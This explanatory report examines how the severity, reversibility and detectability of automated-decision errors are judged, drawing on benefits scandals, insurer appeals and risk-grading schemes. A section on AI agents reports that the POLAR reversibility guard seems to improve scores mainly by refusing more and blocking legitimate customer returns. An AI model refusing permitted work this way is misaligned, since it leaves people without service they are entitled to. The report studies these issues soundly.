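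Compensation can also cost people other benefits. Australia is changing its laws so that the new payments do not count as income for benefit claims, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. The Dutch government made a similar arrangement but can't extend it to parents who have moved abroad. The country they live in now may tax their compensation or reduce their benefits because of it.

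An organisation that doesn't bear the costs its errors impose on claimants will tend to set its threshold for flagging claims too low and accept too many errors. Suppose a missed overpayment costs the benefits agency $450 and correcting a wrongful stop takes $50 of staff time. The threshold is c₁ / (c₁ + c₂), where c₁ is the cost of a wrongful stop and c₂ is the cost of a missed overpayment. If the agency counts only its own costs, the threshold is 50/500, or 0.1. If each wrongful stop also costs the claimant $400, the threshold should be 450/900, or 0.5.

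The state can also make mistakes when it compensates people. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the Dutch finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). NRC's sources said this had delayed help for the real victims. The minister called the account incorrect and incomplete. She argued that postal records show that the tax authority sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent responded. She refused to reassess anyone, because the government had promised parents they could keep what they received. Taxpayers therefore bear the cost of any wrongful award, and parents no longer have to fear another demand for repayment.

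### Classifying the actions of AI agents

AI agents are systems, usually built on language models, that use software tools to carry out tasks. They can edit files, change databases, send messages and make purchases, so their developers also have to decide which actions need permission first. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) distinguish oversight, the chance to stop an action before it takes effect, from reversibility, the chance to afterwards restore whatever it affected. When they rewrote test scenarios to remove oversight, 52.3% of the cases in which the models had acted safely became unsafe.

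Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes of action, assigned before the agent acts.

| Class | What it means | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then report it |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
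| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can take back or compensate for the result | Never act without explicit permission |

An action belongs in R1 only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent or whoever it acts for can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A log of past actions may satisfy the first condition but neither of the others. A message to an outsider is R4 even if the sender can delete it, because the recipient may have read it.

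The same conditions apply to the benefits agency. Marking a payment for suspension is restorable as long as the old record exists, staff can reinstate it, and nobody outside the agency has acted on the change. Once the landlord has charged a late fee, sending the missing $900 is at best compensation.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools. Of the 203 that change something, they put 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1. Even those 31 labels are doubtful, because when Sufi reviewed them, he kept one in R1 and moved the other 30 to a more severe class. He mostly approved ratings that an AI system had suggested, so his review is weak evidence that the new labels are right, but it suggests that people can easily overestimate what they can restore.

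The researchers also tested whether common ways of undoing an action work. In one set of tests, an agent edited a file and someone else later edited a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the later work every time. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both later versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. When both edits were on the same line, the merge changed nothing and left the conflict unresolved.

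Other undo procedures failed in similar ways. In Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, one undo command removed a colleague's later change from the current version history and left the agent's change there. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so the undo would have passed a simple before-and-after comparison. If the benefits agency undid a faulty batch of decisions by restoring last week's database, it would likewise lose every new claim and change of address since then.

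Recovery can also depend on details that a general label omits. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three brought back text from a rich-text editor. They chose these cases to test particular claims and used artificial data, so the results don't show how often undoing an action fails in practice.

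### Inverse, compensating and irreversible actions

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) developed POLAR, a system that looks for a way to undo an agent's action before letting the agent take it. It relies on a hand-written list of which actions undo which others. Each entry has a weight w between 0 and 1 for how confident its writer is in it. POLAR then scores the proposed action.

| Way back | Score |
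|---|---|
| Another action is an exact inverse | w |
| An inverse exists under some condition | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another action compensates, with a loss L | w × (1 − L) |
| The action uses something up for good | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Suppose an agent can cancel a booking for a small fee, with w = 0.9 and L = 0.1. The score is 0.81, just above the 0.80 that Kang and colleagues require. If the fee were larger and L were 0.2, the score would be 0.72 and POLAR would block the booking. A series of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step gives the whole series a score of 0.

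Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models in simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. Most of the clear gains came from weaker models on the airline tasks. In one airline test, the researchers let POLAR accept only exact inverses, of which the airline list had none, so it refused almost every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in a separate run. The clear gains may therefore come from refusing more often and have little to do with reversibility.

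On the retail tasks, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges, because they have effects outside the system. The score measures whether an agent could undo an action, not whether the action is a mistake, and a customer may have good reason to want a return or exchange.

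## Would a later check catch the error?

Most organisations have several downstream checks, meaning steps after the system's output that could stop or correct an error.

| Check | What happens | When it usually acts |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader | Another official or radiologist examines the same case | Before the outcome takes effect |
| Supervisor | A manager watches the process and looks into some cases | Before or after, depending on the arrangement |
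| Audit | Someone re-examines a sample of past cases | After |
| Complaint | The affected person objects informally | After |
| Appeal | The affected person asks for a new decision | After, unless the organisation waits for the result |
| Court | A judge rules on whether the decision was lawful | After, often by years |

A later check can limit the harm but can't prevent all of it. The invented benefits agency could protect claimants during an appeal by paying them until it has ruled. Michigan gave Grant Bauserman no such protection. He protested in time but still lost his tax refund before the state voided its finding.

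An early check is useful only if it finds the error. It is most likely to do so when it is independent, meaning it doesn't tend to fail on the same cases as the system.

### What makes a check independent

Suppose the agency's system flags a claimant because a wage database has credited her with another woman's earnings. An official opens the same database, sees the same earnings and confirms the flag. A phone call to the employer would have exposed the mistake, because the employer has its own records.

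A later check is also more likely to catch an error if it uses a different method from the system's. Robodebt officials who repeated the income averaging would have got the same debt, because the averaging itself was the error. It helps, too, if the official reaches a view before seeing the system's answer and has no stake in agreeing with it. An official with a monthly target for finding overpayments has a reason to confirm the system's flags.

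These measures have drawbacks. Calling an employer takes longer than opening a database, and an official who can't see why the system flagged a claim has to work through the whole file. An outsider with no stake in the result may also know less about benefits law.

Some checks depend on the system to start them. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) gives an example in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), an audit of health insurers. At one insurer, staff were supposed to choose the right tax number for bills from providers with more than one, but a programming error stopped the system from sending them these bills. The system then chose a wrong number itself and rejected the bill for a patient's physical therapy. The insurer discovered the error only after the auditors asked for the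 file, and said it might have affected 163 other bills.

### How much two checks catch together

If two checks each miss 10% of errors and are independent, both miss the same error 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Engineers use the beta-factor model to allow for causes that defeat both checks at once, such as a faulty database that both reviewers use. Let p be the share of errors that each check misses, and let β be the share of those misses that come from a common cause. Both checks then miss an error with probability

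βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term is the chance that the common cause makes both checks miss the error, and the second is the chance that both miss it for separate reasons. With p = 0.1 and β = 0.3, the total is 0.03 + 0.07² = 0.0349, or about 3.5%. This is about 3.5 times the 1% rate for independent checks, even though 70% of each check's misses have separate causes.

The table applies this to the 3,500 wrongful stops at the benefits agency, assuming every check takes place before the payment stops.

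| Arrangement | Errors missed | Wrongful stops that remain |
|---|---|---|
| One check that misses 10% | 10% | 350 |
| Two such checks, independent | 1% | 35 |
| Two such checks, β = 0.3 | 3.5% | 122 |
| Three such checks, β = 0.3 | 3.0% | 106 |
| One that misses 10% and an independent one that misses 20% | 2% | 70 |

A third reviewer who uses the same database prevents only 16 more wrongful stops, because adding such reviewers can't bring the miss rate below βp, which is 3% here. The agency would do better to replace the second reviewer with someone who makes twice as many mistakes but on different cases. The value of 0.3 for β is an assumption, and an agency would have to find out how often its own checks fail together.

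### Measuring independence

Ghanem (2026) proposes a way to do this in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. The paper is about software security, where AI models increasingly write code, defend it and test it for flaws, but the mathematics applies to any system and the person or program that checks it.

For a case x, let b(x) be the chance that the system makes an error, and t(x) the chance that the checker would miss it. If neither influences the other on a given case, the share of all cases in which an error gets past both is

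E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t).

E[b] and E[t] are the averages of b and t over all cases. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when cases that are hard for the system also tend to be hard for the checker. The 1% calculation leaves out the covariance because it only multiplies the two average rates.

Suppose 10,000 of the agency's 98,000 correct claims come from people with irregular earnings. The system wrongly flags 2,500 of these and 1,000 of the other 88,000. An official would miss 40% of the wrong flags on irregular earnings and 10% of the rest. Averaged over all 98,000 claims, the official's miss rate is about 13%, and applying that rate to the 3,500 wrong flags predicts that about 457 will get through. The actual number is 2,500 × 0.4 + 1,000 × 0.1 = 1,100. The prediction is too low because the system and the official both make more mistakes on irregular earnings, even though the official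 never copies the system's answer.

Ghanem's measure, the coincident-failure ratio ρ, is the checker's miss rate on the system's own errors divided by the miss rate on errors that someone else has planted. In this example the official misses 1,100 of 3,500 real errors, or 31%, and would miss 13% of errors planted at random among the correct claims, so ρ is 2.4. A value of 1 indicates that the checker and the system fail independently, and a value above 1 means they tend to fail together. A value below 1 means the checker is better at finding this system's errors than planted ones.

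Ghanem recommends reporting ρ separately for each kind of error. At the agency, the official misses 40% of both real and planted errors on irregular earnings, so ρ is 1 for that group, as it is for everyone else. The overall ρ of 2.4 comes entirely from the mix of cases, which suggests that the agency should train its officials on irregular earnings. If ρ were well above 1 within a group, the agency should look for a shared source of error, such as the wage database.

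The ratio ρ is not enough on its own, because an official who misses 90% of all errors has a ρ of 1 and is nearly useless. An organisation also needs to know the miss rate. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, ρ will be too high. The organisation also has to know the true answer for a sample of real cases and measure again after each system update. Ghanem's main claim is that AI models built from the same material fail together when they write, defend and test software. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis and reports no new experiment.

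The paper does cite evidence from simpler arrangements. Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs written independently by people from one specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in 2026 with AI coding agents and also found many shared failures, concentrated where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Letting three of these programs vote cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Another 2026 study found that a vote among five AI-written programs gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently. Neither 2026 study has been independently reviewed yet. The results suggest that a second AI model is worth having as a check, but catches much less than the simple multiplication implies.

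Using a separate organisation doesn't guarantee an independent check. Under IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying software, the verifier should be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Ghanem points out that two companies can meet all three conditions and still license the same AI model, or use models trained on the same public data. A benefits agency could hire an outside auditor who relies on the agency's own wage records.

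### Why appeals correct few errors

An appeal can be a very good check because the officer may look at new documents and the claimant has every reason to point out the mistake. However, few cases are appealed.

Suppose 10% of the agency's 3,500 wrongly stopped claimants appeal and 80% of them win. Those 350 appeals correct 280 errors, or 8% of the total, and leave 3,220 uncorrected. If the appeal officers never made a mistake, they would correct only 70 more. If twice as many people appealed and 80% still won, the officers would correct another 280.

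Some people don't know that they can object. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, cites a 2023 survey in which 51% of insured adults were unsure whether they could appeal an insurer's refusal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Another 9% thought they could not. Only one in ten of those who had insurance problems in the past year had filed a formal appeal.

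### Appeals against US health insurers

Health insurance has some of the best public data on appeals. Most of it concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people on Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. These insurers often require prior authorisation, which is approval before treatment. The government pays them a fixed amount per person, so they can gain financially by refusing care.

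Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) gives one month of figures from 19 insurers for admissions to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. Those insurers cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026). The table also includes bills for care that people with plans from HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, had already received. The last column is the product of the two before it.

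| Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of all refusals reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| HealthCare.gov, in-network bills, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% to 37% | 0.1% |

The HealthCare.gov success rate is a range because KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of refusals on appeal, but its counts (165,863 upheld out of 262,982 appeals) give 63%. None of the figures separates refusals by software from refusals by staff.

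The 95% overturn rate covers only the refused nursing admissions that were appealed. People with strong cases or determined doctors are probably more likely to appeal, so the rate may not hold for the other refusals. Even if insurers decided every appeal correctly, we would know only that at least 17% of all refusals were wrong and at least 1% were right. Nobody appealed the other 82%, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 17% to 99%.

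A reversal rate can change a lot while the number of errors stays the same. At the benefits agency, 70% of the 5,000 flags are wrong, and 350 wrongly stopped claimants appeal, of whom 280 win. The reversal rate is 56% (280 of 500) if 150 overpaid claimants also appeal and lose, but 78% (280 of 360) if only ten do.

To find the error rate, someone has to examine a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed. HHS OIG did this for 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, using refusals from the first week of June 2019. Coding experts and doctors reviewed the files and estimated that 13% of the prior authorisation refusals met Medicare's coverage rules. An earlier HHS OIG review had found that insurers reversed about 75% of the refusals people appealed between 2014 and 2016. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and the 75% includes refused bills, but an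 insurer could easily have both a 75% reversal rate and a 13% error rate. For example, it would have both if 130 of its 1,000 refusals were wrong and patients appealed 40 and won 30.

In the same sample, 13% of refusals were for requests that met the rules and should have been approved. Insurers had reversed less than a quarter of these within three months (3% of all refusals), mostly after an appeal. Every appeal against one of these refusals succeeded. Reversals could still be slow. One patient with endometrial cancer waited five weeks for a scan that doctors needed to plan her treatment.

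A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was a mistake. As KFF notes, the original request may have lacked a document that the appeal supplied. The 13% also depends on what counts as an error. Insurers had often applied their own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before an MRI, and the inspector general could not tell whether the agency that runs Medicare would allow some of them.

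Reversal rates also depend on who decides the appeal, and the insurer that refused the request decides it first. For inpatient rehabilitation, the share of appealed refusals that were reversed in June 2024 ranged from 14% to 86% across insurers, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. An insurer with a 14% rate may have made fewer mistakes or may be less willing to admit them, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

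### The Post Office Horizon case

Horizon was the accounting system used in UK Post Office branches. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. The UK government's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) describes wrongful suspensions, terminations and prosecutions over more than two decades. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) reports that some people were held responsible for small sums and others went to prison.

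A suspected shortfall could therefore pass through several stages, each a chance to find the error. But an investigation or trial can expose a false record only if someone compares it with evidence from another source. The inquiry found that senior managers should have realised that Horizon made errors. Instead they "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" in prosecutions (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). A prosecutor who assumes the data is accurate will treat a shortfall in the records as proof that money is missing. Further stages that accept the same records add very little protection, as with the third reviewer who used the same database.

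The subpostmasters knew what had happened in their own branches, so their complaints could have been an independent check on Horizon. But in the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, its chair, Nigel Railton, admits that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters". Comparing complaints across branches would have been especially informative, because a single unexplained shortfall may look like theft, but similar reports from many unconnected branches point to a fault in the system.

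The Post Office inquiry's first volume covers the effects on people and their compensation. The rest of the final report was still unpublished in July 2026, when the inquiry's chair issued *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026). The published findings establish that the Post Office defended the records when it prosecuted, but not how far individual investigators and courts checked those records against other evidence.

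### When one check weakens another

People may work less carefully when they know that someone else will check the case, and the arithmetic so far does not include this effect. A first reviewer may approve a doubtful flag because the claimant can appeal, and a second may approve it because the first already has. The people who set the system's threshold may also accept more wrong flags because they expect reviewers to remove them.

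Suppose an agency has one reviewer who misses 10% of wrong flags, and it adds a second. If both relax until each misses 32%, about 10% of wrong flags still get past both (0.32 × 0.32), so the second reviewer has added no protection. With β = 0.3, the same is true when each misses 24%. If they miss more than that, claimants are less protected than they were with one careful reviewer.

HMRC's Child Benefit rollout shows how an organisation can come to rely on a later check. HMRC moved the review of tax records from before each suspension to the end of the process. It did this because it lacked experienced staff, not because it was confident in the later stages, but either way the remaining checks came after claimants' payments had stopped.

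A later check can also make people more careful. In Medicare Advantage, a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its own refusal on appeal. Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and the insurance marketplaces have no such automatic medical review. Large insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid and 43% in the federal marketplace, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The inspector general has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers may look more closely at appeals because they know an outsider will see the ones they reject. That is plausible, but the three kinds of insurance cover different people and treatments, so the gap may have other causes. The 67% also doesn't show a fall from the 80.7%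 in 2024, because the two figures come from different data.

Unlike an ordinary second reader at the agency, the outside reviewer receives cases without anyone having to ask, and a reversal exposes the insurer's mistake. Ordinary appeals give the first reviewer much weaker feedback. Suppose ten officials at the agency each approve 500 of the 5,000 flags. On average, 350 of each official's approvals are wrong, but only 28 are reversed on appeal. An official who judged her work by those reversals would think she was right 94% of the time, when the real figure is 30%.

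## Schemes that turn these criteria into a grade

Engineers, lawyers and governments use formal schemes to turn judgments about harm into a grade, such as "high-risk" or "Level III". The grade usually determines what an organisation must do, for instance whether a person has to make the final decision. The schemes differ on whether reversibility counts, whether an error that is likely to be corrected gets a lower grade, and how to combine the criteria, so the same system can get a low grade for harm under one scheme and a high grade under another.

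### Failure mode and effects analysis

Manufacturers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to decide which possible faults to work on first. A team lists the ways a product or process could fail and scores each one from 1 to 10 on severity (how bad the effect would be), occurrence (how often the cause is likely to arise) and detection (how likely existing checks are to miss the problem). The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and starts with the highest.

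| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, rare, easy to detect | 9 | 2 | 2 | 36 |
| Minor, more common, harder to detect | 3 | 4 | 4 | 48 |

A team that followed these numbers would fix the minor failure before the dangerous one.

Multiplying the scores has no sound basis, because they are only ranks. An 8 for severity is worse than a 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. Raising detection from 1 to 2 doubles the risk priority number, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 11%. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores also produce just 120 different numbers, so very different failures tie. A potentially fatal failure scored 10, 1 and 6 gets 60, and so does a trivial one scored 2, 5 and 6.

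In 2019 the American and German car industry associations published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with an "action priority" of high, medium or low. Teams look up the three scores in a table that gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. Scores of 9, 2 and 7 get a high priority and scores of 6, 5 and 6 get a low one, although the second set has the higher product (180 against 126). Both failures in the table above get a low priority, so the dangerous one now ties with the other instead of ranking second.

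For automated decisions, the detection score would cover both observability and downstream checks. Teams are most likely to get this score wrong because they are judging their own checks. Suppose the invented benefits agency scores detection at 2 because an official confirms every flag. If the official uses the same faulty wage database as the system, the right score might be 8, which would make the risk priority number four times as high.

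### ISO 26262 and the driver who can avert harm

ISO 26262, a safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, grades a hazard on severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how hard it would be for the driver or someone else on the road to avoid the harm.

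A table in the standard converts these scores into a grade. If none of the scores is zero, the table gives the same results as adding them up. A total of 10 gives D, the strictest grade; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For anything lower, ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose a fault could kill someone (S3) in a very common driving situation (E4). If fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm, controllability is C3 and the hazard gets grade D. If at least 90% could, it is C2 and the grade falls to C. If at least 99% could, it is C1 and the grade falls to B. People's ability to avoid the harm can therefore lower the grade by two steps, even though the injury would be just as serious.

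The standard calls for evidence of this. An annex suggests that a manufacturer can generally claim C2 if 20 test drivers all avoid the harm. That result gives 95% confidence that at least about 85% of drivers would avoid it (0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.04).

An organisation that graded its automated decisions this way would need similar evidence about its reviewers. They are also likely to catch fewer errors than drivers do, because a driver can feel the car pull to one side and has every reason to react, while an official reading a claimant's file may see nothing wrong with a false wage record.

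### The UN human-rights test

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) judge the severity of a harm by its scale (how grave it is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediable character (the limits on restoring those people to a position at least equivalent to the one they were in before). A harm can be severe on any one of these grounds, so a grave harm can be severe even if it affects only one person.

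The test produces an order of priority, without scores or a formula. A company that can't address every harm at once should start with the most severe ones and those that delay would make impossible to remedy. The invented benefits agency would therefore put claimants whose rent is due this week ahead of those with savings, even if it owes them all the same amount.

Assessors can interpret terms such as scale and gravity in many ways. Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, complain that many assessment methods define severity with vague or circular words such as "intensity" and "magnitude". For breaches of law, they suggest more concrete questions: whether the law itself marks this kind of breach as serious, whether anyone can reverse it, how long it lasts, how often it recurs, how many people and places it affects, and whether it breaks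 several laws at once.

Malgieri and Santos rate each answer low, medium or high, but they reject any mechanical formula for combining the ratings, because the factors depend on one another. They also distinguish whether a breach is reversible from whether its consequences are. Rejecting a job applicant because he is gay may be an irreversible breach of discrimination law even if he soon finds a better job. A company that publishes a required report late can correct that breach. Malgieri and Santos admit that the boundary isn't always clear.

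### The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act grades most systems by their purpose. Safety components in certain products are high-risk, as are systems for uses listed in Annex III. These uses include recruitment, credit scoring, eligibility for essential public benefits, and pricing of life and health insurance. The rules for these uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for products from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

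The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if its purpose is on a list, even if its error rate is very low. The Act covers only systems that infer their outputs from the input they receive, so it excludes some automated decision-making, however harmful. Robodebt's income averaging was a fixed calculation, so a similar scheme would probably fall outside the Act.

When the European Commission changes the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, Article 7(2) requires it to consider factors including the extent of the harm, how far people depend on the outcome, whether a human can override the system, and whether the outcome is easy to correct or reverse. An outcome that harms someone's health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easy to correct or reverse, whatever technical means exist for doing so. If a claimant lost her home because her benefit was wrongly stopped, repaying the benefit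 would therefore not make the outcome easy to correct.

Article 7(2) gives no weights for these factors, and a company can't use them to argue that its own system should come off the list. The factors have not yet led to any change in the list. In its first review, on 22 May 2026, the Commission found no immediate need to amend it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

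#### The Article 6(3) exemption

A company can, however, claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if its system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, quotes the four conditions, of which the system must meet at least one:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
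- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment that falls under Annex III.

A system that profiles people can't be exempt. The law firm Freshfields calls the exemption a self-declaration because the company that provides the system makes the assessment itself. Market surveillance authorities supervise it.

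The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) would prevent companies from claiming the exemption just because a person approves each decision. Human involvement can help show that a system's own task is minor, but it doesn't change what the system is for. The Commission also wants authorities to assess connected components as a whole, so that a company can't split a high-risk system into apparently harmless parts.

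Software that scores CVs for suitability can be high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice, according to *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's summary of the draft. Enzai, which sells AI governance software, quotes the draft as requiring a narrow reading of the four conditions because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

The guidelines are not final. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) still described them as a draft on 30 July, a week after the extended consultation closed. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. Even that version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act.

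### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they put an automated decision system into use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, guidance dated May 2026, describes 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
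| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact, including duration and reversibility | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

A department adds up its points to get a raw score. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation: measures that reduce the risks, such as consultation, data quality checks, audit trails, privacy protection and a process for challenging decisions. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

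| Impact level | Score | Who may decide | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0% to 25% | The system alone | Assistant deputy minister |
| II, moderate | 26% to 50% | The system alone | Assistant deputy minister |
| III, high | 51% to 75% | A human must make the final decision | Deputy head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76% to 100% | A human must make the final decision | Treasury Board |

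The last two columns come from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which sets revised rules beside the published ones. Under these rules, people still take part in quality assurance at Levels I and II and can override the system.

#### What the 15% deduction changes

Suppose a department has a raw score of 90, which is 53% of 169, or Level III. If it earns 61 mitigation points, or 79% of the maximum, it gets no deduction. If it earns 62 points, or 81%, it deducts 13.5 from the raw score, which leaves 76.5. That is 45% of 169, or Level II, so a human no longer has to make the final decision.

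The first 61 mitigation points therefore make no difference to the level, but one more can remove the requirement for a human decision. The deduction moves systems with raw scores between 51% and about 59% from Level III to Level II, and those between 76% and about 89% from Level IV to Level III. A few systems just above the border between Levels I and II also drop. No system drops by more than one level.

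The deduction also doesn't depend on whether the measures address the risks that produced the score. Consultation accounts for only ten of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could consult nobody and still earn up to 87% of the points. Privacy measures and good record-keeping could help lower the level of a system whose main danger is that it stops people's income.

The directive does prevent a more direct circularity. It requires certain measures at each level, and Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat guidance says that taking them does not change the level. Otherwise, a department at Level III could appoint the required human decision-maker, count that person as a safeguard, fall to Level II and then remove the person.

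#### How the points treat ignorance and severe harm

Under the guidance, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. For the risk questions, however, it means that an unknown risk is scored as if it were low. A department with a true raw score of 90 that couldn't answer questions worth six of those points would score 84, which is just under 50%, so it would be at Level II without earning any deduction.

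Departments first complete the assessment at the start of the design phase, when they are likely to know least. They must repeat it before the system goes into use and review it on a schedule afterwards, which gives them a chance to correct early guesses. But some answers may remain unknown for years, especially if nobody reports the system's errors. Choosing the highest-scoring option instead would give departments a reason to find out, though it might also put harmless systems at Level III until they did.

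Adding up the points can hide severe harm too. A system with every available point for impact and for the type of decision, and none for anything else, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, which is Level II. A real system would score some points in the other areas, but it would need about 26 of them to reach Level III, however permanent the harm it could do.

#### The 2023 and 2024 level descriptions

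The written descriptions of the levels emphasize permanence more than the points do. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes how reversible the effects at each level often are.

| Level | 2023 directive | November 2024 revision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | Easily reversible and brief |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | Likely reversible and short-term |
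| III | Can be difficult to reverse, and ongoing | Difficult to reverse and potentially ongoing |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | Irreversible and perpetual |

The revision hardly changed the wording about reversibility. The larger change was to add the risks of the system's setting and data to the description of each level. Level III, for example, may involve vulnerable clients, personal information or text with no fixed format. The May 2026 guidance gives the same additional grounds, but its section numbers differ from the revision's, so the government evidently edited the directive again.

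The new descriptions match the questionnaire more closely, where questions about data can add more points than questions about impact. They also make the level a poorer measure of severity. Two Level III systems may have little in common if one can cause people to lose their homes and the other mainly handles sensitive files.

### ARC and the single high score

Under the scheme proposed in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), an assessor rates an AI agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its autonomy, how many people it could affect, what data it can reach, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, so low scores can't hide a high one. Full autonomy on a separate five-level scale also puts it in the top tier, which calls for the strictest controls, such as validation by an outside party.

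An agent whose actions nobody can undo is therefore always in the top tier, even if it scores 1 on everything else. This rule is weak because it treats the dimensions as equally important. An agent with a long-term memory scores 3 for persistence, so it is also in the top tier, even if it only answers questions about public documents. If most useful agents end up there, the tier won't help an organisation decide which to examine first.

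ARC also calculates an average score, but the average can't change the tier. An agent is in the lowest tier if every score is 1, and in the middle tier if its highest score is 2. None of the twelve dimensions measures whether anyone would notice an error. An agent that needs human approval for every action gets the lowest score for autonomy, even if the human approves everything without reading it.

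### Should safeguards lower the severity grade?

The schemes disagree about how much credit to give to people and procedures that might stop or correct an error.

| Scheme | Effect of a safeguard on the grade |
|---|---|
| FMEA | Lowers the detection score but not the severity score |
| ISO 26262 | A driver who can avert the harm lowers the grade, but engineers must ignore safety mechanisms built into the system |
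| UN test | Counts only if it makes the harm smaller, less widespread or easier to remedy |
| EU AI Act | Human approval does not exempt a system whose own task materially influences decisions |
| Canada | A large enough set of measures deducts 15% |
| ARC | Approval of each action lowers one score but can't offset a 3 elsewhere |

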